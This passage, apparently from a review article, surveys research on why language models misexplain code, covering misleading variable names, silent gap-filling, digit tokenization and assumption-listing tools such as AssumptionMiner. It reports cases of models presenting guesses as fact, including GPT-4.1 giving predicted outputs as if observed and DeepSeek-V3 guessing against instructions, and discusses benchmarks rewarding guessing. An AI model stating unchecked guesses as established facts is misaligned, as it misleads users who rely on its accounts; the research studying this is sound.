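- close substitutes ("perturbative" naming),
- placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` ("anonymous" naming),
- names taken from an unrelated program ("confusing" naming).

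In one task, a model had to classify whether a description matched a piece of code. GPT-4o-mini was 88.3% accurate with the original names, 84.7% with substitutes, 79.7% with placeholders and 67.9% with names from another program. Most of the decline came from rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of these with the original names but 39% with names from another program.

In the most informative test, each model chose between a description of the code it was given and a description of the program that the confusing names came from. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

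| Names | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Placeholders | 81.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| From the other program | 52.4% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could tell from the structure alone which description was right. When the code had the other program's names, these three models chose that program's description in 21% to 27% of cases. The fourth model, GPT-3.5-turbo, did little better than chance.

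Misleading names also affected free-form answers. Summaries of code with confusing names were closest to the correct description, but they were closer to a description of the program the names suggested than to a random one. In a code-completion task, GPT-3.5-turbo received the start of a function that calculates how far numbers lie from their average. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, the model completed it with code that counts even and odd numbers, although the previous line computed an average.

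The summary scores are less trustworthy because they measure overlap in wording. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.0 even when they shuffled all the symbols in the code into a random order, the same score it got for intact code with placeholder names. A summary can evidently get most of its score by mentioning the right topic.

The researchers tried showing models examples of renamed code with correct answers, or warning them that the names might have changed and telling them to substitute neutral ones first. Several scores on confusing names improved, but none matched the scores on the original code. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) three smaller models on code with placeholder names. CodeT5's summary score on confusing names rose from 11.7 to 15.0, but its score on normal code fell from 22.6 to 20.9. Relying less on names thus made it less accurate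 on well-named code, which makes up most of its work.

The effect almost disappeared in one further test. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type (number, text, list and so on) was clear from nearby code, and asked three models to identify each variable's type. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. This suggests that names matter less when the answer is clear from the code. However, the comparison with the other tasks is imperfect, because the researchers changed only one name per program in this test and nearly all of them in the others.

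The larger models in the study were all more than two years old when it came out. The study also replaced names in the code with identifiers from a random other program, which programmers don't do in practice. Its figures therefore show how much names can mislead these models, but not how often this happens with real code.

### Right steps, wrong summary

A real request for an explanation shows the problem more naturally. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI system to search conversations between users and chatbots for odd behaviour and then find its cause by editing the prompt. One user had asked for an explanation of an animation script that contained this JavaScript function:

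```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. Karvonen and colleagues then varied the prompt and counted the errors in 30 answers to each version.

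| Change to the prompt | Answers that misstate the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Parameters renamed `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |
| `max` kept, `min` renamed `offset` | 7% |
| Comment added that explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| Model asked to look for bugs | 43% |

The error depends on the two names together, and it weakens as they sound less like limits. An accurate comment in the code made little difference. More surprisingly, Gemma usually described the multiplication, rounding and addition correctly, then gave a range that contradicted them. A user could find the mistake by checking the range against those steps, but would be misled if they read only the conclusion.

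These rates come from one function and one model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the researchers were looking for surprising errors, so the rates don't show how common such errors are. They are still unusually good evidence about the cause, because changing only the names removed the error almost completely.

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, observed a similar split in Claude Opus 4.6. When the code was readable, the model corrected wrong names in all of a few exploratory tests. But when Guzmán Lorenzo scrambled programs that contained wrong names and asked the model to make them readable again, it kept the wrong names in all 13 baseline runs. In one program, it kept the name `attraction` for the strength of a repelling force, although the comment beside it correctly described repulsion. Correct descriptions accompanied wrong names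 in 15 of 17 runs. The wrong names also remained in all 12 runs that used either the plain request or instructions such as checking each name against the mathematics. Asking the model to write a fresh version of the program mostly solved the problem, with wrong names in one of five runs for one program and none of five for another.

Keeping the names is arguably correct here, since someone who wants scrambled code restored may want the original names, good or bad. The study is also small, and its only author scored the comments. But it shows that a model can work out what code does and still output a wrong name.

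Some evidence of this also comes from inside models. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise a variable's role. Such roles include keeping the best value so far, as `result` would in a true maximum function, and accumulating a total, as `result` does in the `compute_max` above. Across five small and medium-sized models, the probes ranked a variable that had a given role above one that did not about 91% of the time. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered that figure by less than two percentage points.

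The probes did worse when the researchers edited programs so that a variable no longer played its role. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, but still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the old role. Perhaps the models represent such changes only weakly. Even when a probe can extract information from a model, the model may not use that information when it writes an explanation.

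Rong and colleagues analysed each program to find the statements that its output depends on, then raised the weight that the model gives to those statements while it processes the code. This recovered much, and sometimes all, of the accuracy lost on scrambled code. The models they tested were small and fairly old, but at least for those, part of the problem was that they gave too little weight to the statements that determine the output.

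### People, reasoning models and agents

Misleading names fool people too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which familiar-looking cues gave programmers a false first impression of a program. They also cite work in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster, so it would be odd to want a model that ignores names altogether.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) asked models and 50 computer science students to predict the output of the same 20 short functions. The table shows results for the students, grouped by experience, and for the two strongest models. Both are small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

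| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Experts | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Both models did well without meaningful names but lost 11 to 12 points when the names were misleading. Step-by-step reasoning evidently doesn't remove the problem in models of this size. The "experts" did better with misleading names than with the original ones, and Le and colleagues think this is because the experts paid attention to the code's structure. They may be right, but the experts were also undergraduates, and with so few participants the improvement could be due to chance.

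Misleading names hinder even agents that can search a whole project and run code to find out what a function does. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents real bugs to fix in well-known open-source projects, but replaced names defined in the projects' code with plausible but unrelated ones, such as `LedgerSuite` for `QuerySet`, without changing how the programs behaved. The share of bugs fixed fell from 44.6% to 37.2% for GPT 5.1, from 46.8% to 40.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The agents also needed 33% to 112% more steps.

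Chen and colleagues also had two of the agents answer 144 questions about how three projects work, which is closer to explaining software. Renaming lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100, but DeepSeek-v4-Flash's only from 73.0 to 72.5. The DeepSeek agent explored the renamed code much more, taking about 35 steps per question compared with 7 for GPT-5.4-mini. In the bug-fixing task, it also spent nearly a third of its extra steps running small pieces of code. So an agent can make up for bad names if it investigates the code thoroughly enough.

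The models had seen these projects in training, so part of the drop in bug-fixing when the projects were disguised probably came from losing the help of memory rather than from understanding the code less. Of 110 bugs reported after GPT-5.4-mini's release, the agent fixed 19 (17.3%) whether or not the researchers had disguised the project. With so few fixes, the test could have missed a modest effect.

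None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.2's much better results on altered programs, described earlier, and Opus 4.6's corrections of readable code both suggest that newer models read code more carefully. It is unclear how much the newest models still rely on names.

### Which errors this accounts for

Reliance on names is a good explanation for claims that fit a function's name but contradict its code, such as GPT-4's description of the altered `get_min` and the imaginary database lookup in `getJobID`. A function's name can also influence a model when the function's code isn't in the model's input. When Shen and colleagues moved such names away from the places where the program uses them, accuracy at matching code to descriptions fell by a further two to four points. In the phone-number example, `clean` and `digits` together make it natural to assume that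 only digits remain.

Familiar code patterns can also mislead a model, even when they contain no meaningful names. Karvonen and colleagues describe a user who pasted the output of a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs source code from a compiled program. Gemma explained the expression `*&a5` as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising the code, but it was a by-product of the decompiler. Gemma gave the same explanation when shown only the expression, so it had probably learned to associate the expression with that explanation.

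The year-length error from the previous section doesn't fit this account. GPT-4.1's prompt contained no code, and no name in it could have suggested that `0199` has three digits. The model may have followed a familiar pattern, since a number that gains a digit is a common kind of boundary, but nobody has tested that.

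## Why do models fill gaps instead of saying that information is missing?

In the phone-number example, the model assumed that `clean` leaves only digits, without saying so. It could have written that the code of `clean` was missing and asked the user to paste it. There are four plausible reasons why models fill gaps like this: the prompt contains too little information, training rewards guesses, models have trouble identifying individual digits, or the instructions leave no room for caveats. Only the effect of missing input has good experimental support. The other explanations rest mostly on argument, or on tests of something other than explanations of software.

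### Too little to go on

Suppose a user gives a model the signature of `round_price`, a function that takes a number and returns a whole number, and two examples: 2.4 becomes 2, and 2.6 becomes 3. The function probably rounds to the nearest whole number, but it might turn 2.5 into 3, as JavaScript's built-in rounding does, or into 2, as Python's does. A model that writes "rounds halves up" has supplied the rule most people learn at school, which nothing in the prompt supports.

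Language models learn to produce likely text, so one would expect them to fill a gap with whatever is typical. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They asked models to explain the moves of computer-controlled agents in a simulated disaster, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The models never saw the agents' programs, but the agents followed fixed strategies, so the researchers knew the right answers.

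Some prompts described only the simulation and the move. Others added a record of situations the agent had been in and what it did in each. Instead of this record, the rest gave a decision path, a list of the checks that led to the move, such as whether a room was still unexplored. To produce these paths, the researchers trained a decision tree, a simple set of branching rules, to imitate the agent.

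The most revealing moves fitted two strategies equally well. For example, an engineer walking east might be going to clear rubble, or might be exploring every room first and ignoring the rubble for now. The table shows the share of GPT-4's explanations that identified the agent's strategy. An expert checked 20 explanations for each combination.

| What GPT-4 received | Agent clears rubble first | Agent explores first |
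|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Record of situations and moves | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent wanted to clear rubble and rescue people as soon as possible. That is the typical goal in a rescue simulation, so GPT-4 looked fairly competent until the agent did something else. Even with the decision path, only 35% of the explanations in these ambiguous cases identified the exploring agent's exact goal.

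The decision path also led to far fewer hallucinations, but the record of situations and moves sometimes led to more hallucinations than no record. After examining the explanations, Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was more cautious when given neither, making fewer assumptions but also explaining less accurately. If that is right, a few sample outputs could make an explanation of software worse by giving the model just enough material to make assumptions from. However, the researchers tested this only on simulated agents and fairly old models. The decision path was also a tidy list of rules, so some of its advantage may have come from the format rather than the extra information.

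Written requirements leave the same kind of gaps. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026), Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, turn 20 descriptions of software into class diagrams, which show a program's main parts and how they relate. One description was of a film shop that orders a film when it is not available. The model added a supplier and a restocking order, neither of which was in the description. In another case, it turned "new patient information" into a date of birth and a gender, each with its own data type. Both examples are quite sensible domain assumptions.

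DeepSeek-R1 departed from the requirements more often when the description was short and simple. The rank correlation between these departures and a complexity score based on word and sentence counts was −0.375. This fits the idea that models fill more gaps when they get less input. But the researchers didn't vary the length of any description, so something else about the short ones could be responsible. They found no clear link between the number of errors and the length of the model's reasoning. That isn't surprising if the missing facts aren't in the prompt, since longer reasoning won't reveal them.

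A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made fewer errors overall than R1 on the same descriptions, about five per attempt compared with seven. But it averaged about three departures from the requirements per attempt, compared with two for R1. This is weak evidence because the newer model made only 20 attempts, but it suggests that a model can get better at carrying out its plan without getting better at detecting missing information.

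A model can sometimes fill a gap from its training data, which may include the missing file if it belongs to a popular public library. The training data can't include a small company's private settings, and Gao and colleagues list private code as a case where hallucinations are more likely.

### Tests that reward guessing

When input is missing, a model can only answer by guessing, but that doesn't explain why it answers at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the way researchers train and test models encourages guessing. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

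Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Such a model gives every statement a probability, so it can also serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. If this classifier can't tell valid statements from errors, the model must also be producing errors. The paper proves that

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

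where err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_IIV is how often the classifier is wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors ("IIV" stands for "Is it valid?"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is usually small after pretraining.

If a person doesn't appear in the training text, there are 364 wrong dates for their birthday and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. No pattern helps the classifier tell the right date from the wrong ones, so err_IIV is close to ½ and err is close to 1. The maximum length in a private settings file is a similar but less extreme case, because some limits are much more common than others.

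Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual benchmarks discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, in which models fix real bugs and automated tests decide whether each fix works.

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect to earn

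p − (1 − p) · k

from a guess. If the model is 60% sure that `MAX_LEN` is 15 and errors cost nothing, a guess earns 0.6 points on average, so guessing beats admitting ignorance. In fact it would do so even if the model were only 1% sure. If an error costs 3 points, the same guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

| Cost of an error | Average score if 60% sure | Average score if 90% sure | Guessing pays above |
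|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 0.0 | 90% |

If a test deducts t/(1 − t) points for an error, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above t. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but this formula gives 3.) They want existing tests to adopt such penalties and state them in the instructions, so that the confidence required for answering is explicit.

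The arithmetic correctly describes the best strategy for a test-taker, but it doesn't show that models guess because of the tests. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model with different penalties and count how often each one reports missing information. The paper has no such experiment. It does report that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, even though the prompt requested an answer only if the model knew it. The model clearly guessed against instructions, but the example doesn't show why.

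Tests are also not the only influence on a model. The paper notes that training on human preferences has reduced some hallucinations. And in the child-welfare setting, Zhang and Coston found that GPT-6 Sol usually named an assumption when it chose the method but never when the user dictated the method. A general habit of guessing doesn't easily explain that difference.

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, raises a different objection to relying on "I don't know". A useful system has to go beyond what it has seen, and will then sometimes be wrong. For example, someone who has told a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x · 2 = x + x would not want it to answer "I don't know" when asked for 1 · 2. Explanations of software also have to go beyond what the model has been shown. Almost any claim about a pasted function depends on something outside it,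 if only on the programming language working as documented, so a model that refused to answer whenever anything was missing would explain almost nothing.

An explanation that states its assumptions is often better than a guess or a refusal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. They also acknowledge that their definition of an error excludes cases that nobody can judge from the prompt and response alone, such as when a model takes a question about phones to mean mobile phones but the user meant landlines. Many assumptions about software can't be judged that way either, because only the missing file shows whether they are true, so the proof about pretraining doesn't strictly cover them. The point about grading could still apply, since a model that practises on questions with known answers gets little practice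 at noticing that a file is missing. This extension of the paper's argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Digits that a model does not see

Sometimes the information is in the prompt but the model can't easily get at it. Before a language model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. When they asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7.

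DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly found one D. According to the paper, this suggests that the problem lies in the model rather than in the question being unusual. Searching the web wouldn't help, because the answer is already in the prompt.

In explanations of software, this kind of error matters whenever a claim depends on length, such as the width of a field or where a program cuts off a name. It is a mistake rather than an assumption, but it affects readers similarly because the model outputs an unchecked number with no warning.

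The way GPT-4.1 splits text into tokens may have contributed to its claim that a year field grew from 3 to 4 digits, when both years had four. If its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, `0199` becomes `019` and `9`, while `0200` becomes `020` and `0`. This could make the digits hard to count, particularly for a model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. But both years split the same way, so this wouldn't explain why the model gave them different lengths.

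All of these counting results come from models released in early 2025 or earlier. Models now normally reason before answering. In August 2026, OpenAI removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" from its rules for model behaviour, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Current models can probably count the characters in a short string when they spell it out. There seem to be no recent figures on how often they miscount when they answer quickly, or when the count is a minor detail in a longer explanation.

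### No room for the caveat

GPT-4.1 wrote its claim about the year field under a 150-character limit and an instruction to avoid speculation. Either could plausibly have led it to omit a caveat but keep the claim that needed it.

The earlier explanation of `check_phone` shows how a length limit could lead a model to drop its assumptions. The first 124 of its 212 characters describe what the function does, and the rest list three assumptions. If the limit were 150 characters, the easiest edit would be to delete everything from "assuming" onwards. The shortened explanation would be just as likely to be wrong, but it would sound like a fact.

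A model can state its assumptions even under a length limit. "Accepts 7 to 15 digits if MIN_LEN is 7, MAX_LEN is 15 and the form blocks letters" includes all three assumptions in about 80 characters by leaving out the introduction. GPT-4.1 also fit a caveat into its claim about the year field.

No experiment seems to have varied the length limit and counted how many assumptions the explanations still state. Andersson and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, collected 240 explanations from three models, half of them about Python code, but they asked for 135 to 150 words in every explanation of code. Sam-Bodden's test of short summaries, described earlier, didn't compare them with longer ones, and it counted missing behaviour rather than missing assumptions.

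The effect of telling a model not to speculate is even less clear. The model can respond by dropping an unsupported claim, or by keeping the claim and dropping the word "probably". Rahmanian and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models much more detailed instructions to justify each part of a diagram with a quotation from the requirements, to invent no data types or quantities, and to avoid speculative additions. The diagrams' combined score for completeness and correctness rose by an average of 4.0 points out of 100 across 13 cases.

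So a ban on unsupported content can help, at least when the model has to give evidence for what it includes. But the same prompt also told the models to reread the requirements for anything they had missed, which may account for some of the improvement. The researchers scored only the finished diagrams, so the result doesn't show what happens to caveats in an explanation.

Even a user who sets no length limit may get a short answer, because developers adjust how much their models say. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said that this reflected user feedback. If users dislike caveats, a company has a commercial reason to remove them, apart from any effect on test scores. Less "declarative phrasing", however, should make a model sound less certain. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI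 Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI also made GPT-6's answers more concise in October 2026 for people on its free and cheapest plans. Neither announcement gives figures on whether useful caveats were lost too.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have not asked their models to fill gaps silently. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The February 2025 version had sections titled "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty", as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Both were guidelines, the lowest level of authority in the document, so other instructions could override them.

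The October 2025 version told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. It also recommended expressing uncertainty to limit the harm from errors (OpenAI, 2025). Only some of the assumptions in an explanation are about intent, such as whether the user wants to know a function's purpose or its actual behaviour. The value of `MAX_LEN`, however, is a fact about the software, so the advice to express uncertainty fits it better.

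An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The guidance on premises could matter for explanations too. A user who asks "Why does `check_phone` reject letters?" assumes that it does, and a model that just answers the question accepts that assumption.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. OpenAI also changed some default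 behaviours and removed most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the new version probably keeps the substance of the earlier advice on assumptions.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), likens OpenAI's new Model Spec to Anthropic's constitution, the written principles that guide Anthropic's models. It also reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec and is looking for new training methods to change this. OpenAI has had tests for how well its models follow the Spec since March 2026, when Guo and Wolfe introduced them in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. A published rule is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants, but users can't rely on it to conclude that an explanation without caveats makes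 no assumptions.

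## Does asking a model to list its assumptions help?

Models often leave out the assumptions their explanations depend on, so an obvious remedy is to ask for them. Nobody seems to have tested this on explanations of existing software. The closest evidence comes from two tools, one that lists the assumptions in newly generated code and one that lists those in written requirements. With the right prompt, models find many assumptions, but they also invent some and miss others.

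### Asking the user or stating the assumption

A model that gets an ambiguous request can ask the user what they meant, or it can answer and state its assumptions. Wu takes this distinction from a 2024 paper by Stoica and colleagues and notes that most research so far has been about asking questions. For example, ClarifyGPT (2024) checks whether several programs written for the same request behave alike, and asks the user a question if they don't. HumanEvalComm (2025) gave models coding tasks with inconsistent, ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, and found that the models usually wrote code instead of asking.

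A clarifying question delays the answer, and the user has to deal with it before they know whether it matters. Wu also objects that such questions are hypothetical, because they concern what might matter, whereas a list of assumptions can cover the choices the model actually made. Stating assumptions requires nothing from the user up front, but they later have to read the list, decide which items are important and check them. If a central assumption is false, the whole explanation may be useless.

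The drawbacks of asking questions are a bit different for explanations. Someone who requests new code decides what it should do, so they can answer a question such as "Do you want the numbers or their positions?" A shop manager who asks what `check_phone` does can't be expected to know what `clean` removes, since that's part of what they want to find out, but they may be able to paste the code of `clean`. So the most useful question is usually a request for a missing file, and it's worth asking when the file is easy to get and much of the explanation depends on it. Otherwise, a short condition such as "if MAX_LEN is 15" is enough.

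### Seven requirements for explaining a boundary

From the feedback of the software professionals in their survey, Akbarova and colleagues drew seven requirements for tools that explain boundaries:

1. The level of detail suits the reader, with a short version for experts and expandable definitions for everyone else.
2. Technical terms link to standards or documentation, and possibly to the source code that causes the behaviour.
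3. Every explanation presents its information in the same order.
4. At least one additional pair of inputs on either side of the boundary shows how the behaviour changes.
5. If a boundary depends on rules of the subject, such as whether a year can be negative, the explanation gives the reasoning or assumptions behind it.
6. Users can question or challenge any part of the explanation in a conversation.
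7. The explanation appears in tools that programmers already use, such as code editors, optionally with a diagram.

The order in the third requirement has five parts. The table applies it to the earlier email checker, and the example's wording is original to this text.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid condition | The checker accepts single dots inside the part before the @ sign. |
| Invalid condition | It rejects two dots in a row. |
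| Input-output pairs | `a.b@example.com` is valid; `a..b@example.com` is invalid. |
| Justification | RFC 5322 does not allow two dots in a row here, assuming that the checker follows it. |
| Links | The text of RFC 5322, or the checker's code |

A fixed order makes it easier to compare several boundaries, and one survey respondent had asked for the valid case to come first. But this order puts the general rules before the evidence. Only the two addresses in the third row are certain, and the two conditions above them generalise from one example each. The order also has no separate place for assumptions, so they have to go into the justification, where a reader in a hurry may not reach them.

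Akbarova and colleagues also suggest that users could "lift" an assumption and have the model generate the explanation again without it. If a user lifted the assumption that the checker follows RFC 5322, the new explanation could still describe what happened to the two addresses, but it could no longer give the standard as the reason. This shows how much of the explanation would be left if the assumption were false, which is a good way to decide whether to check it, but it doesn't show whether the assumption is true.

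The seven requirements reflect what people said they wanted, so it's unclear whether explanations that meet them are more often correct. Correctness isn't one of the requirements, but *Automated Exploration and Explanation of Software Boundaries* (Akbarova, 2026), a thesis that includes this study, concludes that correctness and consistency are prerequisites for adoption.

### The byte counter's limit

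Akbarova and colleagues tested several of the requirements by adding them to the prompt. They used GPT-4.1 with the same settings as before but removed the 150-character limit. The example they print explains the function that converts a number of bytes into a readable size. Survey respondents had found the original explanations hard to follow because of an unexplained error message, `BoundsError("kMGTPE", N)`.

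The new explanation places the boundary between the second and third of these inputs. EB stands for exabytes, and one exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes.

| Input in bytes, as printed | Output according to the explanation |
|---|---|
| 999...38 | 999.9EB |
| 999...39 | 1000.0EB |
| 999...40 | BoundsError(kMGTPE, 7) |
| 999...41 | BoundsError(kMGTPE, 7) |

GPT-4.1 then stated the assumption that the function supports sizes up to exabytes, using the unit list "kMGTPE", and does not handle sizes that need a larger unit. This is correct and makes the error message understandable. The letters stand for kilo, mega, giga, tera, peta and exa, and the error occurs because the function looks for a seventh letter in a list of six. The stated assumption barely counts as one by the earlier definition, since the error message prints the list.

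The problems are in the rest of the explanation, where GPT-4.1 wrote that the function fails because 1000 exabytes "is not representable with the available units". But GPT-4.1's own table of outputs shows the function printing 1000.0EB. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about the program.

The other problem, which takes some arithmetic to find, is that the explanation very probably misplaces the change from 999.9EB to 1000.0EB. It puts the change one byte before the error, but the function rounds to one decimal, so it should print 1000.0EB for everything from about 999.95 EB upwards. Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, found this kind of rounding in a byte counter with the same unit list, which printed 99.9 kB for 99,949 bytes and 100.0 kB for 99,950. They also treated the change from 999.9 EB to 1000.0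 EB and the change from 1000.0 EB to an error as separate boundaries.

The journal version of their paper, *Automated black-box boundary value detection*, gives the exact location of the error. The last input that worked was 999,999,999,999,994,822,656 bytes, about 5.2 million bytes short of 1000 EB. The distance from the rounding change to 1000 EB is

1000 EB − 999.95 EB = 0.05 × 10¹⁸ bytes = 5 × 10¹⁶ bytes

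so the two boundaries are about 50 quadrillion bytes apart, not one byte. If the function in the newer study works the same way, the first row of the table should be 1000.0EB.

This is an inference, not a finding of either study. Akbarova and colleagues abbreviate the inputs, and the last digits differ from those in the earlier study, so the two studies may have used different versions of the function. The full numbers are probably in *Boundary Candidates Generated by the SETBVE Framework for Integer-Input FUTs* (2025), a public dataset of boundary pairs for 30 functions.

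The wrong row probably came from the requirement for additional examples. Each prompt in the original study contained one pair of inputs with their outputs, and the revised explanation contains two. Unless the researchers supplied the second pair, GPT-4.1 had to predict its outputs, because it could not run the function. It then presented its guesses in the same format as the real outputs and didn't mention them under "Assumption". So the list of assumptions included something already settled and omitted something false. A tool that meets the fourth requirement should run the program to get the extra outputs.

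Akbarova and colleagues call this a preliminary trial and consider the new explanations an improvement. That seems right for the error message, but the extra length also allowed two mistakes that would hardly have fitted into 150 characters.

### How AssumptionMiner works

AssumptionMiner, which Wu presented in July 2026, lists assumptions in a more systematic way. It works on generated code, in four steps:

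1. A model writes code for the user's request.
2. A model receives the request and the finished code. It first lists every design decision that the request does not require and names a realistic alternative to each. It then turns the list into records with fixed fields.
3. A program links each record to the lines of code that it concerns.
4. The user confirms or changes each assumption, and a model rewrites the lines linked to the changed ones.

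One of Wu's examples is a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, a piece of text that proves the user has logged in. The code stores passwords in a form scrambled by MD5, a method that is no longer secure. A record has these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A label such as A1 |
| Category | One of six, here security |
| Description | The assumption in ordinary language: the code scrambles passwords with MD5 |
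| Rationale | Why the model made this choice |
| Alternatives | Other choices that fit the request, such as bcrypt, a stronger method |
| Code references | The file and lines involved, here the function `hash_password` |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Severity | Low, medium or high |

Wu describes AssumptionMiner as producing code and assumptions together, but the prompt for the assumptions takes finished code as its input. The model therefore infers the assumptions from the code instead of recording them as it writes. This makes the "rationale" field doubtful, because the model may just generate a plausible reason. But working from finished code also means the same prompt could be used on code that somebody else wrote.

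The six categories differ greatly in how often they occur in Wu's 180 test tasks:

| Category | Example of an assumption | Tasks with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The list is not empty | 86% |
| Error policy | Bad input leads to `False` and not to an error | 81% |
| Performance | Speed matters more than memory | 76% |
| Data format | The result is a pair of positions | 75% |
| Persistence | The program keeps data only until it stops | 4% |
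| Security | MD5 is good enough for passwords | 3% |

The last two categories are rare because short programming exercises seldom store data or handle passwords. Wu wrote 30 new tasks partly to include assumptions of these kinds. Domain assumptions have no category of their own. A maximum phone-number length would presumably count as input validation, and a date format as either input validation or data format.

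AssumptionMiner links an assumption to code by searching the relevant kinds of code for words from the assumption, then narrowing the match to a few lines. On 109 assumptions that two developers had checked, it found roughly the right lines for 57%, compared with 61% for a plain keyword search, whose matches were less tight on average, and 64% for a language model. A link counted as right if the lines it shared with the correct answer made up at least half of all the lines in either. A user who follows one of these links will therefore fairly often end up in the wrong place.

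When a user changes an assumption, AssumptionMiner alters less of the program than the alternatives. The average difference between the old and new code was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 when a model edited the whole program and 0.55 when it wrote the program again. But only 83% of AssumptionMiner's revised programs compiled, compared with all of those from the other two methods. Most failures happened because a change in one place broke something elsewhere. For example, after a switch from MD5 to bcrypt, the lines that handle a wrong password no longer matched the rest of the code. Wu didn't test whether the programs that compiled did what the user wanted.

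Removing an assumption from an explanation can cause similar trouble. If a user removes the assumption that `clean` leaves only digits, the sentence "accepts numbers of 7 to 15 digits" has to change too, because the function may be counting characters that aren't digits. Explanations are short, so regenerating the whole text is probably safer than patching one sentence.

### What AssumptionMiner's scores mean

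Wu tested AssumptionMiner on 180 small Python tasks, including 150 from two well-known benchmarks. The programs averaged 11 lines. A reference list contained 676 assumptions, or 3.8 per task, and Wu compared the models' lists with it using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × matches / (assumptions listed + assumptions in the reference)

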